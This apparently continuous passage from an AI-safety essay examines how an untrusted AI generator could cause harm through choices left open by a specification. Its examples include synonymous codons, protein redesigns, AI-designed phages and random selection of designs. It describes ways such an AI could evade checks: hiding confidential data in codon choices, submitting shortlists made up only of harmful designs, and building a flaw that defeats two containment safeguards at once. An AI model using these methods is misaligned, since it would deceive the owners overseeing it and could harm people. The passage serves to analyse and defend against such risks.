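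Parts lists, tolerances and type approval limit which objects the owner will accept, ideally to ones so similar to familiar objects that their unlisted properties are likely to be familiar too. They don't provide the complete list of properties that the objection is about. An untrusted AI that has to design a shelf from standard steel brackets, with generous safety margins and no unusual connections, has little opportunity to do harm through an unknown property. If the owner asks the same AI for a new alloy or a new drug, there is no closely similar one whose track record would be evidence that it is safe, so the owner has to rely on tests to find whatever is wrong with it.

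## Biological designs: equivalent sequences and living products

The genetic code, the table that relates DNA to protein, creates leftover choices that are easy to count, whereas nobody can list every property of a new drug.

DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA). A ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, then reads the copy three letters at a time. Each group of three, or *codon*, either specifies an amino acid or marks the end of the protein. There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon. Leucine, serine and arginine have six each, while methionine and tryptophan have one each.

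Suppose the owner asks an untrusted AI for DNA that encodes the short chain Met-Leu-Ser-Arg-Trp. The valid set contains

$$1 \cdot 6 \cdot 6 \cdot 6 \cdot 1 = 216$$

sequences, which gives the AI just under 8 bits of choice. For a protein of 300 amino acids with about three codons each, there are some $3^{300}$ sequences, and the choice grows to

$$300 \times \log_2 3 \approx 475 \text{ bits}.$$

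A short program can check any of these sequences by looking up each codon in the table, so false acceptance is hardly a concern. Biologists call replacing a codon with another for the same amino acid a *synonymous* change. If cells responded only to the amino acids, synonymous changes would be inert for anyone who wanted the protein, and the generator's 475 bits of choice would be no more harmful than a choice between two proofs in Lean.

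### A silent change with an effect

The human gene MDR1, also known as ABCB1, encodes a pump that pushes many drugs out of cells. A common variant changes one letter in a codon for isoleucine, but the new codon also specifies isoleucine. According to *A Systematic Review of ABCB1 Polymorphisms and Antiseizure Medication Resistance*, Kimchi-Sarfaty and colleagues showed in 2007 that this "silent" variant changed the timing of the pump's folding and insertion into the cell membrane, and that this altered which substances the pump handles. *Polymorphisms in the xenobiotic transporter Multidrug Resistance 1 (MDR1)*, a Danish study of bowel cancer, notes that the variant affected the transport of the heart drug verapamil but not of the immune-suppressing drug rapamycin.

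The proposed explanation is that a protein starts to fold while the ribosome is still building it. If the ribosome pauses at a different point, the part already built may settle into a different shape. The time a step takes can therefore change the product, whereas a program's running time doesn't normally change its answer.

Researchers have also proposed that the variant makes the mRNA less stable, so cells produce less of the pump. The Danish researchers therefore expected red and processed meat to carry the most cancer risk for people with the variant. They found the opposite, but caution that the gene has so many variants that it is hard to tell which one is responsible. *Computational Analysis of MDR1 Variants Predicts Effect on Cancer Cells* examines mRNA folding as a possible explanation. Whichever explanation is right, a checker that only looks up codons would accept both versions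 of the gene.

### The dispute over yeast

Shen, Song and colleagues (2022) tried to find out how often synonymous changes matter by studying 21 genes instead of one. They made 8,341 yeast mutants, each with a change in one of those genes, and compared their fitness, meaning how well they multiplied, with that of unaltered yeast in a rich medium. Three quarters of the synonymous mutations significantly reduced fitness. The effects of synonymous mutations were distributed much like those of mutations that change an amino acid.

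Kruglyak, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Insufficient evidence for non-neutrality of synonymous mutations*, argued that the experiment couldn't support this conclusion. Shen's team had made the mutants in two rounds of editing. They first deleted 150 letters from each gene, then inserted versions of the missing stretch that each differed from the original by one letter. Either round could have introduced mutations elsewhere in the genome. To measure the effect of those mutations, the team would have needed to put the original 150 letters back into each of the 21 strains with deletions. Instead, they compared all the mutants with one unaltered strain, which they had made by repairing only one of the genes.

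That strain may also have been unusually healthy. It came from a single colony, and researchers are unlikely to pick a sickly one as their standard of comparison, while each mutant's score averaged many colonies of varying health. This matters because most of the reported effects were tiny, with the median mutant's fitness at 0.988, or 1.2% below the unaltered strain.

Shen's team had rebuilt some mutants and grown them separately as a check, but Kruglyak and colleagues point out that the team mostly chose mutants with larger effects. Among the rebuilt mutants that had originally scored at least 0.981, the median growth rate was 0.997 of normal. Kruglyak and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't disprove the original result.

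Shen's group later ran a better-controlled experiment. *Synonymous mutations in essential genes infrequently produce fitness effects* (Rao, Sokirniy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group found it had overestimated the size of the effects but still maintained that most synonymous mutations are harmful.

Rao and colleagues ran their own test in human cells, targeting 8,558 possible synonymous mutations in 128 genes that the cells need to grow. They repeated the experiment with an editing tool that attaches to DNA but can't change it, and discarded any effect that also appeared there. When they retested promising results one at a time, only 2 of 24 apparent effects of synonymous changes were confirmed, compared with 11 of 12 for *missense* changes, which alter an amino acid. They estimated that 0.28% of their synonymous edits affected growth, and that missense edits were about 38 times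 as likely to do so.

The human experiment has the stronger controls, but it measured only growth in a laboratory dish. A change like the one in MDR1 could alter which drugs a pump removes without slowing growth. *Protein language models reveal evolutionary constraints on synonymous codon choice* adds that some evolutionary pressures on codons are too weak for a short laboratory experiment to detect. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a recent review, concludes that the question needs more data.

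An AI that writes a whole gene makes hundreds of these choices at once. Suppose that 0.28% of synonymous changes have an effect, independently of one another. If a gene differs from the natural version at 300 codons, the chance that at least one of the changes matters is

$$1 - 0.9972^{300} \approx 57\%.$$

This figure is rough because Rao's estimate applies to edits that could change more than one letter, and to genes in which cells are unusually sensitive to damage. The estimate also describes random changes, whereas a hostile AI needs only one harmful sequence, however rare. The AI would have to find that sequence, though, and biologists still disagree about how a single letter affects MDR1.

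### Messages in a genome

A person reading DNA can see which letter occupies a position even if the choice makes no difference to the cell. In *Creation of a bacterial cell controlled by a chemically synthesized genome*, Gibson, Glass and colleagues (2010) built a bacterial genome of 1.08 million letter pairs from a sequence stored on a computer. They transplanted it into a cell of a related species and obtained cells controlled only by the synthetic genome. The genome included "watermark" sequences that mark it as synthetic, and the cells survived with them.

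A DNA position that could hold any of the four bases can store two bits. A thousand such positions could store 2,000 bits, or a message of 400 letters at five bits each. The 475 bits of codon choice in a single gene would hold about 95 letters. An AI with access to confidential data could pass it this way to anyone who sequenced the DNA and knew the code. Testing whether the cell or the protein works wouldn't reveal the message.

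The owner can remove the choice of codons by asking the AI only for the amino acids. A trusted program then writes the DNA, always using the same codon for each amino acid. The resulting gene may work poorly, because the fixed rule ignores folding, but the AI can't have hidden anything in the codons. The rule doesn't cover DNA outside genes, and it leaves the AI free to choose the protein.

### A protein that did its job

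In a protein of 400 amino acids, there are about 73 billion ways to change exactly three of them. If the owner specifies only the protein's function, any version that performs that function is valid.

The drug company Novo Nordisk changed three amino acids in factor VIIa, a protein that helps blood clot, to make it act more strongly. The resulting drug, *vatreptacog alfa*, was still more than 99% identical to the natural protein, according to the company's statement in BioSpace's *Novo Nordisk A/S Halts Development of Hemophilia Drug* (2012). It was meant for people with hemophilia whose immune systems make antibodies against the usual replacement clotting factors. These patients could already take NovoSeven, the company's version of factor VIIa without the three changes.

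Novo Nordisk's *Efficacy and safety of NNC 0078-0000-0007 in treatment of acute bleeding episodes* (2013) reports a trial in 72 patients from 18 countries. For each bleed, patients were randomly given either vatreptacog alfa or the older drug, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main measure was whether the patient needed any other clotting treatment within 12 hours. None was needed in 318 of 340 bleeds treated with vatreptacog alfa (93.5%) and 211 of 227 treated with the older drug (93.0%). After 48 hours, the success rates were 83.5% for vatreptacog alfa and 76.2% for the older drug.

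However, eight patients (11%) developed antibodies against vatreptacog alfa. In one blood sample, the antibodies appeared to partly block the drug. In four patients, they also bound weakly to the older drug, NovoSeven. All the patients with antibodies who had further bleeds during the trial still responded well to treatment, but Novo Nordisk judged the risk unacceptable and abandoned vatreptacog alfa. No one had reported such antibodies in these patients with NovoSeven. An immune reaction had already left some patients unable to use the usual treatments, and the new antibodies could have made another treatment ineffective for them.

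Antibodies against a drug can weaken it, and scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration warn in *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science* that these antibodies can also be life-threatening. A test of clotting alone would not have measured this danger, just as the old heparin test missed the contaminant.

*Application and opportunities for machine learning and artificial intelligence* describes later laboratory tests that traced the problem to fragments containing the altered amino acids. Researchers then found two other variants that were about as potent but activated immune cells no more than the natural protein did. The valid set therefore seems to have included safer proteins that worked as well, but nobody knows whether they would be safer in patients, because few if any trials have compared an original drug with a version redesigned to avoid antibodies.

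Even if the owner accepted only sequences that already occur in people, the problem could remain. *Clinical MAPPs* notes that this restriction is generally helpful for antibody drugs, but that even a fully human sequence can provoke an immune response. The restriction would also exclude most new proteins, including vatreptacog alfa.

### When the tested organism is not the one that persists

A manufacturer can stop making a protein drug that causes problems, but a living product can keep reproducing on its own. Each copy may contain mutations, and organisms can also exchange genes, so the owner may end up with a genome that differs from the one they tested.

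Let $D(y)$ contain an organism $y$ and everything that could descend from it in use, including the results of gene exchange. With $H$ again standing for everything that would do serious harm, a test of the original organism can at best show that $y \notin H$. The owner needs

$$D(y) \cap H = \varnothing.$$

$D(y)$ can be very large. A genome of 5,400 letters has 16,200 possible single-letter changes and about 131 million possible two-letter changes. Most of these will be fatal or make little difference, but no one can test them all.

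King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) started from a genome of that size in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, first released as a preprint in 2025. A *bacteriophage*, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. The researchers used AI models trained on DNA to write complete phage genomes, with a well-studied natural phage as a template. They hoped to find new ways to treat bacterial infections. Phages don't infect people, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, and the researchers targeted a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

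The specification mainly required a design to look like a complete phage genome, seem suited to the target strain, and differ from known phages. It didn't fix how fast the phage should multiply or how it might change over time.

Computer checks could show only that a design looked right. The researchers built 285 of the designs, and 16 produced phages that could infect the target and stop its growth. Designs very close to a natural genome worked most often, with success rates of up to 46%.

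Nine of the 16 working phages had exactly the genome that the AI had written. The other seven had acquired chance mutations while the researchers were building or growing them, and some would not have worked without those mutations.

The researchers tested the 16 phages on eight strains of *E. coli*. All of them inhibited the target strain, and none inhibited six of the others. But 15 also inhibited the remaining strain, which nobody had previously linked to the template. The template inhibits it too, so the result was unexpected only because knowledge of the natural phage was incomplete. Tests on eight strains of one species can't show what a phage would do to the many other bacteria it might encounter.

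The phages also differed in ways the specification left open. When the researchers grew all 16 together with the template, three of the new phages outcompeted the rest. A phage's similarity to natural ones didn't predict how well it competed. Some designs contained extra stretches of DNA outside any gene. Removing such a stretch killed one phage but left two others viable. The researchers describe these effects as hard to predict.

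The clearest case of a product changing after its design came from a test on bacteria that had evolved resistance to the template. A mixture of the template and the 16 new phages couldn't stop these bacteria at first, but it could after one or two further rounds of growth. A comparable mixture of natural phages still failed after five rounds.

The phages that overcame the resistance were not among the 16 designs. One had a genome made of five segments from two of the AI's phages, plus two new mutations. Another had four segments from three phages and one new mutation. The researchers welcomed this because a treatment that adapts to resistant bacteria could be valuable. But nobody had designed or checked the two genomes before they appeared, and a specification for the original 16 would not have covered them.

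The same unpredictability makes it harder for a hostile AI to plan the harm. To exploit evolution deliberately, the AI would have to predict which changes would occur and spread, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict even what a single stretch of DNA would do. An AI that understood evolution much better than its owner would have more opportunity to exploit it.

### Trials, containment and built-in dependence

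A defender of biological design can reply that people take precautions beyond a single test before they release a new organism or drug. They try it on a few subjects before many, keep it contained, and can alter an organism so that it can't survive outside the laboratory. These precautions can limit harm from properties that nobody has listed.

Staged trials worked for vatreptacog alfa, because the antibodies appeared before the drug went on sale. But a trial of 72 patients would have had a 48% chance of missing a reaction that affects one person in a hundred. Trials can also end before a slow effect appears. A living product can also change over generations, and a short test covers few of them. In an earlier experiment that King and colleagues cite, the template phage went through about 13,000 generations in 180 days. At that rate, a six-hour test would cover only about 18 generations. If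 the product can spread, withdrawal also becomes harder at each stage, because stopping the trial no longer removes it.

Containment protects people outside the laboratory only while it works. King and colleagues worked at the safety level appropriate for phages and harmless bacteria, with extra precautions. People choose a safety level based on what they expect an organism to do, so an organism with an unexpected property may be in a laboratory that isn't secure enough for it. Staying close to a familiar template makes unexpected properties less likely. A product meant for use outside the laboratory, such as a phage treatment, eventually has to leave containment.

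The developers of one of the AI models also left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. King and colleagues report that this prevented the original model from designing such viruses, including ones that infect people. This safeguard suits a specialized model whose training data the developers control, but it would be harder to rely on with a general AI that was trained on broad data and may hide what it can do.

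An engineer can make an organism unable to survive outside the laboratory by removing its ability to produce a substance it needs and supplying that substance in its food. If the organism escapes, it should die, but a mutation might restore the missing ability, or the organism might find the substance elsewhere. If one cell in a trillion can survive without the supplement, a large industrial tank, which might hold $10^{15}$ cells, would contain about a thousand survivors.

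Making the organism depend on two unrelated substances should make survivors much rarer. If each dependence fails independently in one cell in a trillion, both fail in one in $10^{24}$. But as with two proof checkers, multiplying the rates is safe only if no single flaw defeats both. An untrusted AI that designed the whole genome could have included such a flaw, so the owner should get the dependences from someone else and add them after the AI has finished.

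Even a dependence that never fails doesn't prevent every harm. The organism can still affect people inside the laboratory, or patients who receive it together with the substance it needs. It can also pass genes to other organisms before it dies, and some bacteria can take up DNA from dead cells. An organism that acquires a gene in this way doesn't need the substance, because only the original organism was made to depend on it.

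## Whether the kind of output or its use sets the danger

If the owner deletes a proof after checking it, the generator's choice of proof can do no harm. An organism can go on changing after its owner has stopped using it. Programs seem to fall somewhere in between. This suggests a ranking by kind of output, with proofs the least dangerous, then programs, then physical designs. The argument for it has three premises:

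1. People can use a proof for its verdict alone, and every valid proof then has the same effect.
2. People have to run a program to benefit from it, but it runs on a machine that they can describe.
3. A physical object meets the whole world, which nobody can describe completely.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives another reason to separate proofs from programs. Repairing a broken proof cannot change the theorem, but many changes to a program alter its specification, for example by adding a side effect. People who rely on a program therefore have to check what each change did, while those who rely only on a theorem can ignore changes to its proof as long as it still passes the checker.

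The second premise guarantees less than it seems to. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge list performance, usability and security against unknown attacks as properties that are difficult or impossible to formalise. A description of the machine helps to formalise performance, but usability also depends on people. The problem is worse for physical objects. According to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, no engineered system in the world yet has the kind of strong guarantee that advocates of provably safe designs hope for.

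The argument also compares unlike things. Its first premise is about the safest thing people can do with a proof, while the other two are about what people normally do with programs and objects. To compare them fairly, let $s(V,u)$ be the selection harm for the valid set $V$ under use $u$, and let $U$ contain every use that would give the owner what they wanted. The ranking is then a claim about

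$$\min_{u \in U} s(V,u),$$

the selection harm under the safest use that is still worth having. It doesn't follow that a particular proof, used in a particular way, is safer than a particular program.

An owner can also delete a program after checking it. If a company wants to know whether any sorting program fits in 200 bytes, an AI can submit one, and the company can check it, record that it exists and delete it. But people rarely want to know only that a program exists, whereas they often want to know only that a theorem is true. Even checking a new drug carries some risk, because somebody has to make it and test it on living things.

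### Cases that cross the order

The table starts with the deleted proof and then gives seven cases that test the ranking.

| Output and use | What the use draws on | Can people list the relevant observables? | Can the owner withdraw it? | Can a trusted step remove the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, deleted after checking | The verdict | Yes, there is only one | Nothing remains to withdraw | Yes, by deleting the proof |
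| Proof that mathematicians study | Its method and wording | No, anything in it may affect a reader | The file, but not what readers learned | Only names, comments and layout |
| Function extracted from a proof | The values it returns | Yes for values; speed needs a machine model | Yes, until other work depends on it | Yes, if a search for the least answer is feasible |
| Pure function with one correct answer, run in isolation | The answer | Yes, if the isolation holds | Yes, apart from answers already used | The answer is fixed; a wrapper can fix the timing |
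| Program with network access | Its answers and every message it sends | The messages, but not all their effects | The program, but not data it has sent | Only for behaviour that the step fixes |
| Bolt from a catalogue | The strength and fit of a familiar part | No, but similar bolts have a long record | Usually, by replacing it | Largely, if a trusted buyer picks the bolt |
| New molecule | All its effects on bodies and surroundings | No | Only if it breaks down or people can collect it | A random pick removes selection, but not typical harm |
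| Self-copying organism | Its effects and those of its descendants | No | Perhaps not | A random pick fixes only the starting organism |

The isolated function is a program, yet it gives the generator less influence than a proof that mathematicians study. The function's answer is fixed, and no other information leaves its isolated environment. Mathematicians who study the proof may learn from it, build on it or be misled by it.

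The bolt is a physical object, but it leaves the generator very little to choose. If 40 bolts in the catalogue fit the hole and carry the load, the generator has about 5.3 bits of choice. It could still do some damage by picking stainless steel for an aluminium frame near the sea, where contact with the steel makes the aluminium corrode faster. But the manufacturer makes the same bolts for everyone, so the generator can't add a hidden flaw to this one. By contrast, a program with network access could send all the company's files to a stranger.

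The extracted function counts as a program, even though it came from a proof. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related arrangement, in which an AI returns an answer with a machine-checkable proof. The owner can discard the proof but wants to use the answer. If several answers satisfy the condition the proof establishes, the AI still chooses among them.

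Cases that otherwise look alike can differ in whether the output can be withdrawn after use. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, came into use around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither toxic nor flammable. According to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, CFCs were well suited to refrigeration because they react little near the ground, but for the same reason they accumulated until air currents carried them to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them down there, and a single chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

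An international treaty agreed in 1987 has since phased out CFCs. Even so, the amount of one common type, CFC-12, was only 2.8% lower in 2020 than in 1993. The main ozone-depleting gases have atmospheric lifetimes of about 1 to 100 years. If a gas has a lifetime of 100 years and all emissions stop, the share left after 50 years is

$$e^{-50/100} \approx 61\%.$$

An owner can unbolt a bad bracket in an afternoon.

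### Taking the choice away from the generator

If a trusted step makes the final choice, the generator's preferences no longer matter. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires a similar step, in which explicit, audited criteria outside the predictor decide whenever several coherent outputs are available. The criteria may use the predictor's own estimates of harm. That is reasonable for the honest predictor the paper describes, but an untrusted generator could invent estimates to steer the choice.

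If the owner only wants to know whether a proof is valid, the trusted step can delete the proof after checking it, and the owner loses nothing. An owner who wants to read the proof can standardize its names and layout, but the generator still chooses the method. Christiano's extraction procedure was meant to remove that choice too, but it fails if the genies coordinate.

For programs, the owner could try rewriting whatever the generator submits into a standard form. A compiler does some of this by discarding comments and layout. But Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) points out that compilers don't try to prove a program correct and "just faithfully translate it", so source code that sends a password to a stranger compiles into a program that does the same.

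Rewriting also can't protect a property that the rewriting tool doesn't represent. Most programming languages have no way to specify that a program must run in constant time. Trail of Bits says that until recently, developers who needed this had to write part of the program in low-level machine instructions, which is easy to get wrong. The company has now extended LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, to preserve the property, but the owner still has to know that timing matters and ask for it.

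No tool can rewrite every program into a standard form so that any two programs that always give the same answers become identical. With such a tool, people could check whether any two programs always agree by rewriting both and comparing the results. Computer scientists have proved that no program can do this check in every case.

For a function with few possible inputs, a cruder method works. The owner runs the untrusted program in isolation on every input, records the answers in a table, and deletes the program. A trusted program then looks up answers in the table. If the specification allows only one answer for each input, every valid program produces the same table. A lookup might still leak information through the processor's cache, but it would leak the same information whichever program the generator had written, so the leak adds nothing to selection harm. The table has 65,536 entries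 for 16-bit inputs, but it would need about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64-bit inputs, which is far too many.

Physical designs have no equivalent of that table, because the owner wants the object itself. The natural substitute is to pick a valid design at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap with only one rotten apple in it, where the chosen apple is very likely to be safe.

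*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) explains when choosing at random helps. It considers an agent that seeks high rewards in a world where faults make some bad situations look rewarding. An agent that goes straight for the highest reward may end up in one of those situations. The proposed agent first explores every situation, then picks at random among those with high rewards. This helps because the faults coincide with what the agent prefers. The paper notes that randomizing would achieve nothing if the faults were scattered at random.

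The paper compares this to Quicksort, a method of sorting a list by repeatedly splitting it around a chosen item. On a million items, it takes around 20 million steps on average, but up to about a trillion at worst. Someone who knows how the program chooses the item can prepare a list that triggers the worst case. If the program chooses at random, they can't prepare such a list, but the average case is no faster.

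For some tasks, even a typical plan that works would be dangerous. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from MIRI, an organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, considers a plan picked at random from those that would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing a way to run a human brain on a computer. It argues that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, even though no hostile mind had chosen it. A plan that succeeds at something so hard would need capabilities that are dangerous in other ways. It would also be more likely to succeed if it seized resources and removed possible threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat.

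This argument generalizes Christiano's worry about generic cancer cures. It is based on what such plans would need, and nobody has checked it by counting plans. It also concerns extremely ambitious goals, so it gives no reason to think that most designs for simple objects like shelf brackets are lethal.

The result also depends on what "random" means. MIRI weights plans by their length in some formal language. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected to a related picture in which AI training picks at random among all the neural networks that perform well. He wrote that training favours simple networks, so the random pick should be among those, though he wasn't sure how much this mattered to the main argument. The choice of distribution could matter a great deal to anyone who wants to pick a design at random, since short plans or simple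 molecules might be safer or more dangerous than the rest.

*Embedded Agency* raises a further difficulty, which is how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide what level of risk to accept. Small risks add up. If 1% of valid designs do serious harm and a company builds 100 of them, picked independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Someone also has to carry out the random draw. A trusted program could propose random candidates and keep the first that passes the check, but if only one candidate in a trillion is valid, it would need about a trillion checks. An owner who could run that many checks would hardly need the AI. If the AI supplies a shortlist instead, it chooses what the list contains. Suppose a million designs are valid and a thousand of them are harmful. The AI can submit only those thousand, and any random pick will then be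 harmful.

Even a perfect random draw reduces only selection harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead counts the harm that releasing a prediction adds over withholding it. This measure is also useful for designs, alongside selection harm. For Christiano's cancer cures, the added harm would be large even though selection harm is close to zero. An owner who picks at random should check the added harm before building anything.

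With organisms, the draw determines only what the owner releases, and the organism can change afterwards. The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that multiplies in the person who takes it, and on rare occasions the virus has regained its ability to cause paralysis and spread. Scientists engineered a more stable version of the vaccine against type 2 polio. Tushabe, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Higher stability of novel live-attenuated oral poliovirus type 2 (nOPV2)*, studied 231 samples of the engineered virus collected in Uganda after campaigns that reached about 10 million children each.

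The engineering mostly worked. In 222 of the samples, the virus had not exchanged genetic material with other viruses. But three samples, all from one sewage collection, contained a strain that had lost every major engineered change through such exchanges. That strain was about as dangerous in mice as natural polio. *Emergence of vaccine-derived poliovirus strains from the novel oral polio vaccine* reports a similar loss in the Central African Republic in 2023.

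The Ugandan strain did not spread widely. Tushabe and colleagues think this was probably because so many people were vaccinated, and they recommend continuing to use the vaccine with careful monitoring. Nobody hostile chose the original design, and a trusted committee picking at random among equally stable designs would have faced the same risk.

### Does only the use matter?

One objection to ranking outputs by kind is that no kind of output does harm until someone uses it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) says that a very capable AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. A proof on a disk, a program that nobody runs and a drawing of a bridge that nobody builds are equally harmless. The choice between the two proofs about larger primes matters to an owner who runs them, but not to one who only records the theorem.

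A defender of the ranking can reply that the kind of output limits which uses are possible, and so determines much of what is in $U$ in the formula above. For example, knowing that some bridge would hold isn't enough to get people across a river, because they need a particular bridge to be built. Proofs do well in the ranking because $U$ often includes a use with no selection harm, which it usually doesn't for drugs.

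Chemists have a similar dispute. Regulators separate a chemical's *hazard*, an intrinsic property that could cause harm however people use the chemical, from *exposure*, which depends on how much of it reaches a living thing and where. Scheringer and Cousins (2026), in *Is Persistence a Hazard?*, argue that *persistence*, a chemical's resistance to breaking down, doesn't fit properly into either category. Like toxicity, persistence comes from the molecule's structure, but it also makes exposure longer, higher and more widespread.

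Critics reply that sand, water and nitrogen are persistent too. Scheringer and Cousins accept that persistence matters only when combined with a harmful effect, but say that nearly all the organic chemicals they discuss have one at a high enough dose. People often discover such effects late. In 2002, West Virginia's drinking water guideline for PFOA, a persistent industrial chemical, was 150 micrograms per litre. In 2025, the US limit was 4 nanograms per litre, 37,500 times lower.

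Their argument exposes a weakness in the view that only use matters. An owner may decide to use a gas only inside refrigerators, but if they leak and the gas lasts a century, that decision doesn't determine where the gas goes. The same is true of a vaccine virus that passes between people. Of the 84 children and other contacts whose samples contained the Ugandan vaccine virus, Tushabe and colleagues could confirm vaccination for only 7, and they think some of the others had probably caught the virus from someone else.

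The view that use sets the danger would be true if everything that happens to an output counted as part of its use, but it would then no longer help an owner decide what to ask for. Before the output exists, the owner needs to know which uses are available and whether they can keep the output to the one they choose. They can permanently delete a proof, and they can confine a program for as long as its isolation holds. With a persistent molecule or a living organism, they may be able to choose only the first use.

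### What the safe uses cost

The safest way to use an untrusted proof is to learn only that the theorem is true, but this loses most of what mathematicians value in a proof. In the comments on paulfchristiano's post about genies, someone asked what people could do with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they couldn't do by assuming it was true. Another commenter replied that proving something so hard usually means understanding deeper structures. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, made so much progress on a broader conjecture that others proved it in full a few years later.

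The commenter's simplest example is the cubic equation. Take

$$x^3 = 15x + 4.$$

Anyone can check that 4 is a solution, because both sides equal 64. But the general formula that sixteenth-century mathematicians found for such equations gives

$$x = \sqrt[3]{2 + \sqrt{-121}} + \sqrt[3]{2 - \sqrt{-121}}.$$

To get from this to 4, they had to calculate with square roots of negative numbers, which they might otherwise have dismissed as meaningless. The two cube roots are $2 + \sqrt{-1}$ and $2 - \sqrt{-1}$, and their sum is 4. If an oracle had output only "4 is a solution", they would have had the right answer but no reason to take complex numbers seriously.

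How much usefulness a program loses when isolated depends on its task. A function that converts temperatures works just as well in isolation, or when replaced by a table of its outputs. A program that books flights has to contact airlines, so isolating it defeats its purpose. The owner can restrict which sites it contacts and what it sends, but each restriction may also rule out a cheaper ticket.

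Choosing a physical design at random gives up quality. Suppose the valid brackets weigh between 50 and 500 grams, and the owner wants a light one. A uniform draw from that range of weights gives 275 grams on average. The owner could require a bracket under 60 grams, but the remaining designs would be closer to the limits of the material and less like brackets with a long track record.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers a broader version of the same idea, in which an AI optimizes less strongly for its target so that it is less likely to find harmful ways of meeting it. The paper predicts that this would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of the AI's planning. Deleting a proof after checking it avoids that loss, since the AI can search as hard as it can and the owner gives up only what the proof would have taught them.

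The same property can make a molecule both useful and dangerous. CFCs made good refrigerants partly because they react with so little. Scheringer and Cousins note that manufacturers often build persistence into products to make them last. Both researchers favour designing chemicals that break down into harmless substances after use, but acknowledge that this is hard to do without losing the durability customers want.

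Mathematicians may be able to gain some understanding of why a theorem is true without reading an untrusted proof. They could write down twenty possible intermediate steps and ask the AI to prove or disprove each one. The checker would return only "proved", "disproved" or "no answer". The AI could still mislead them by giving no answer on the most revealing step, but it couldn't get a false step marked as proved, and the mathematicians would write the final proof themselves. This would work only for people who can already guess what the intermediate steps might be.
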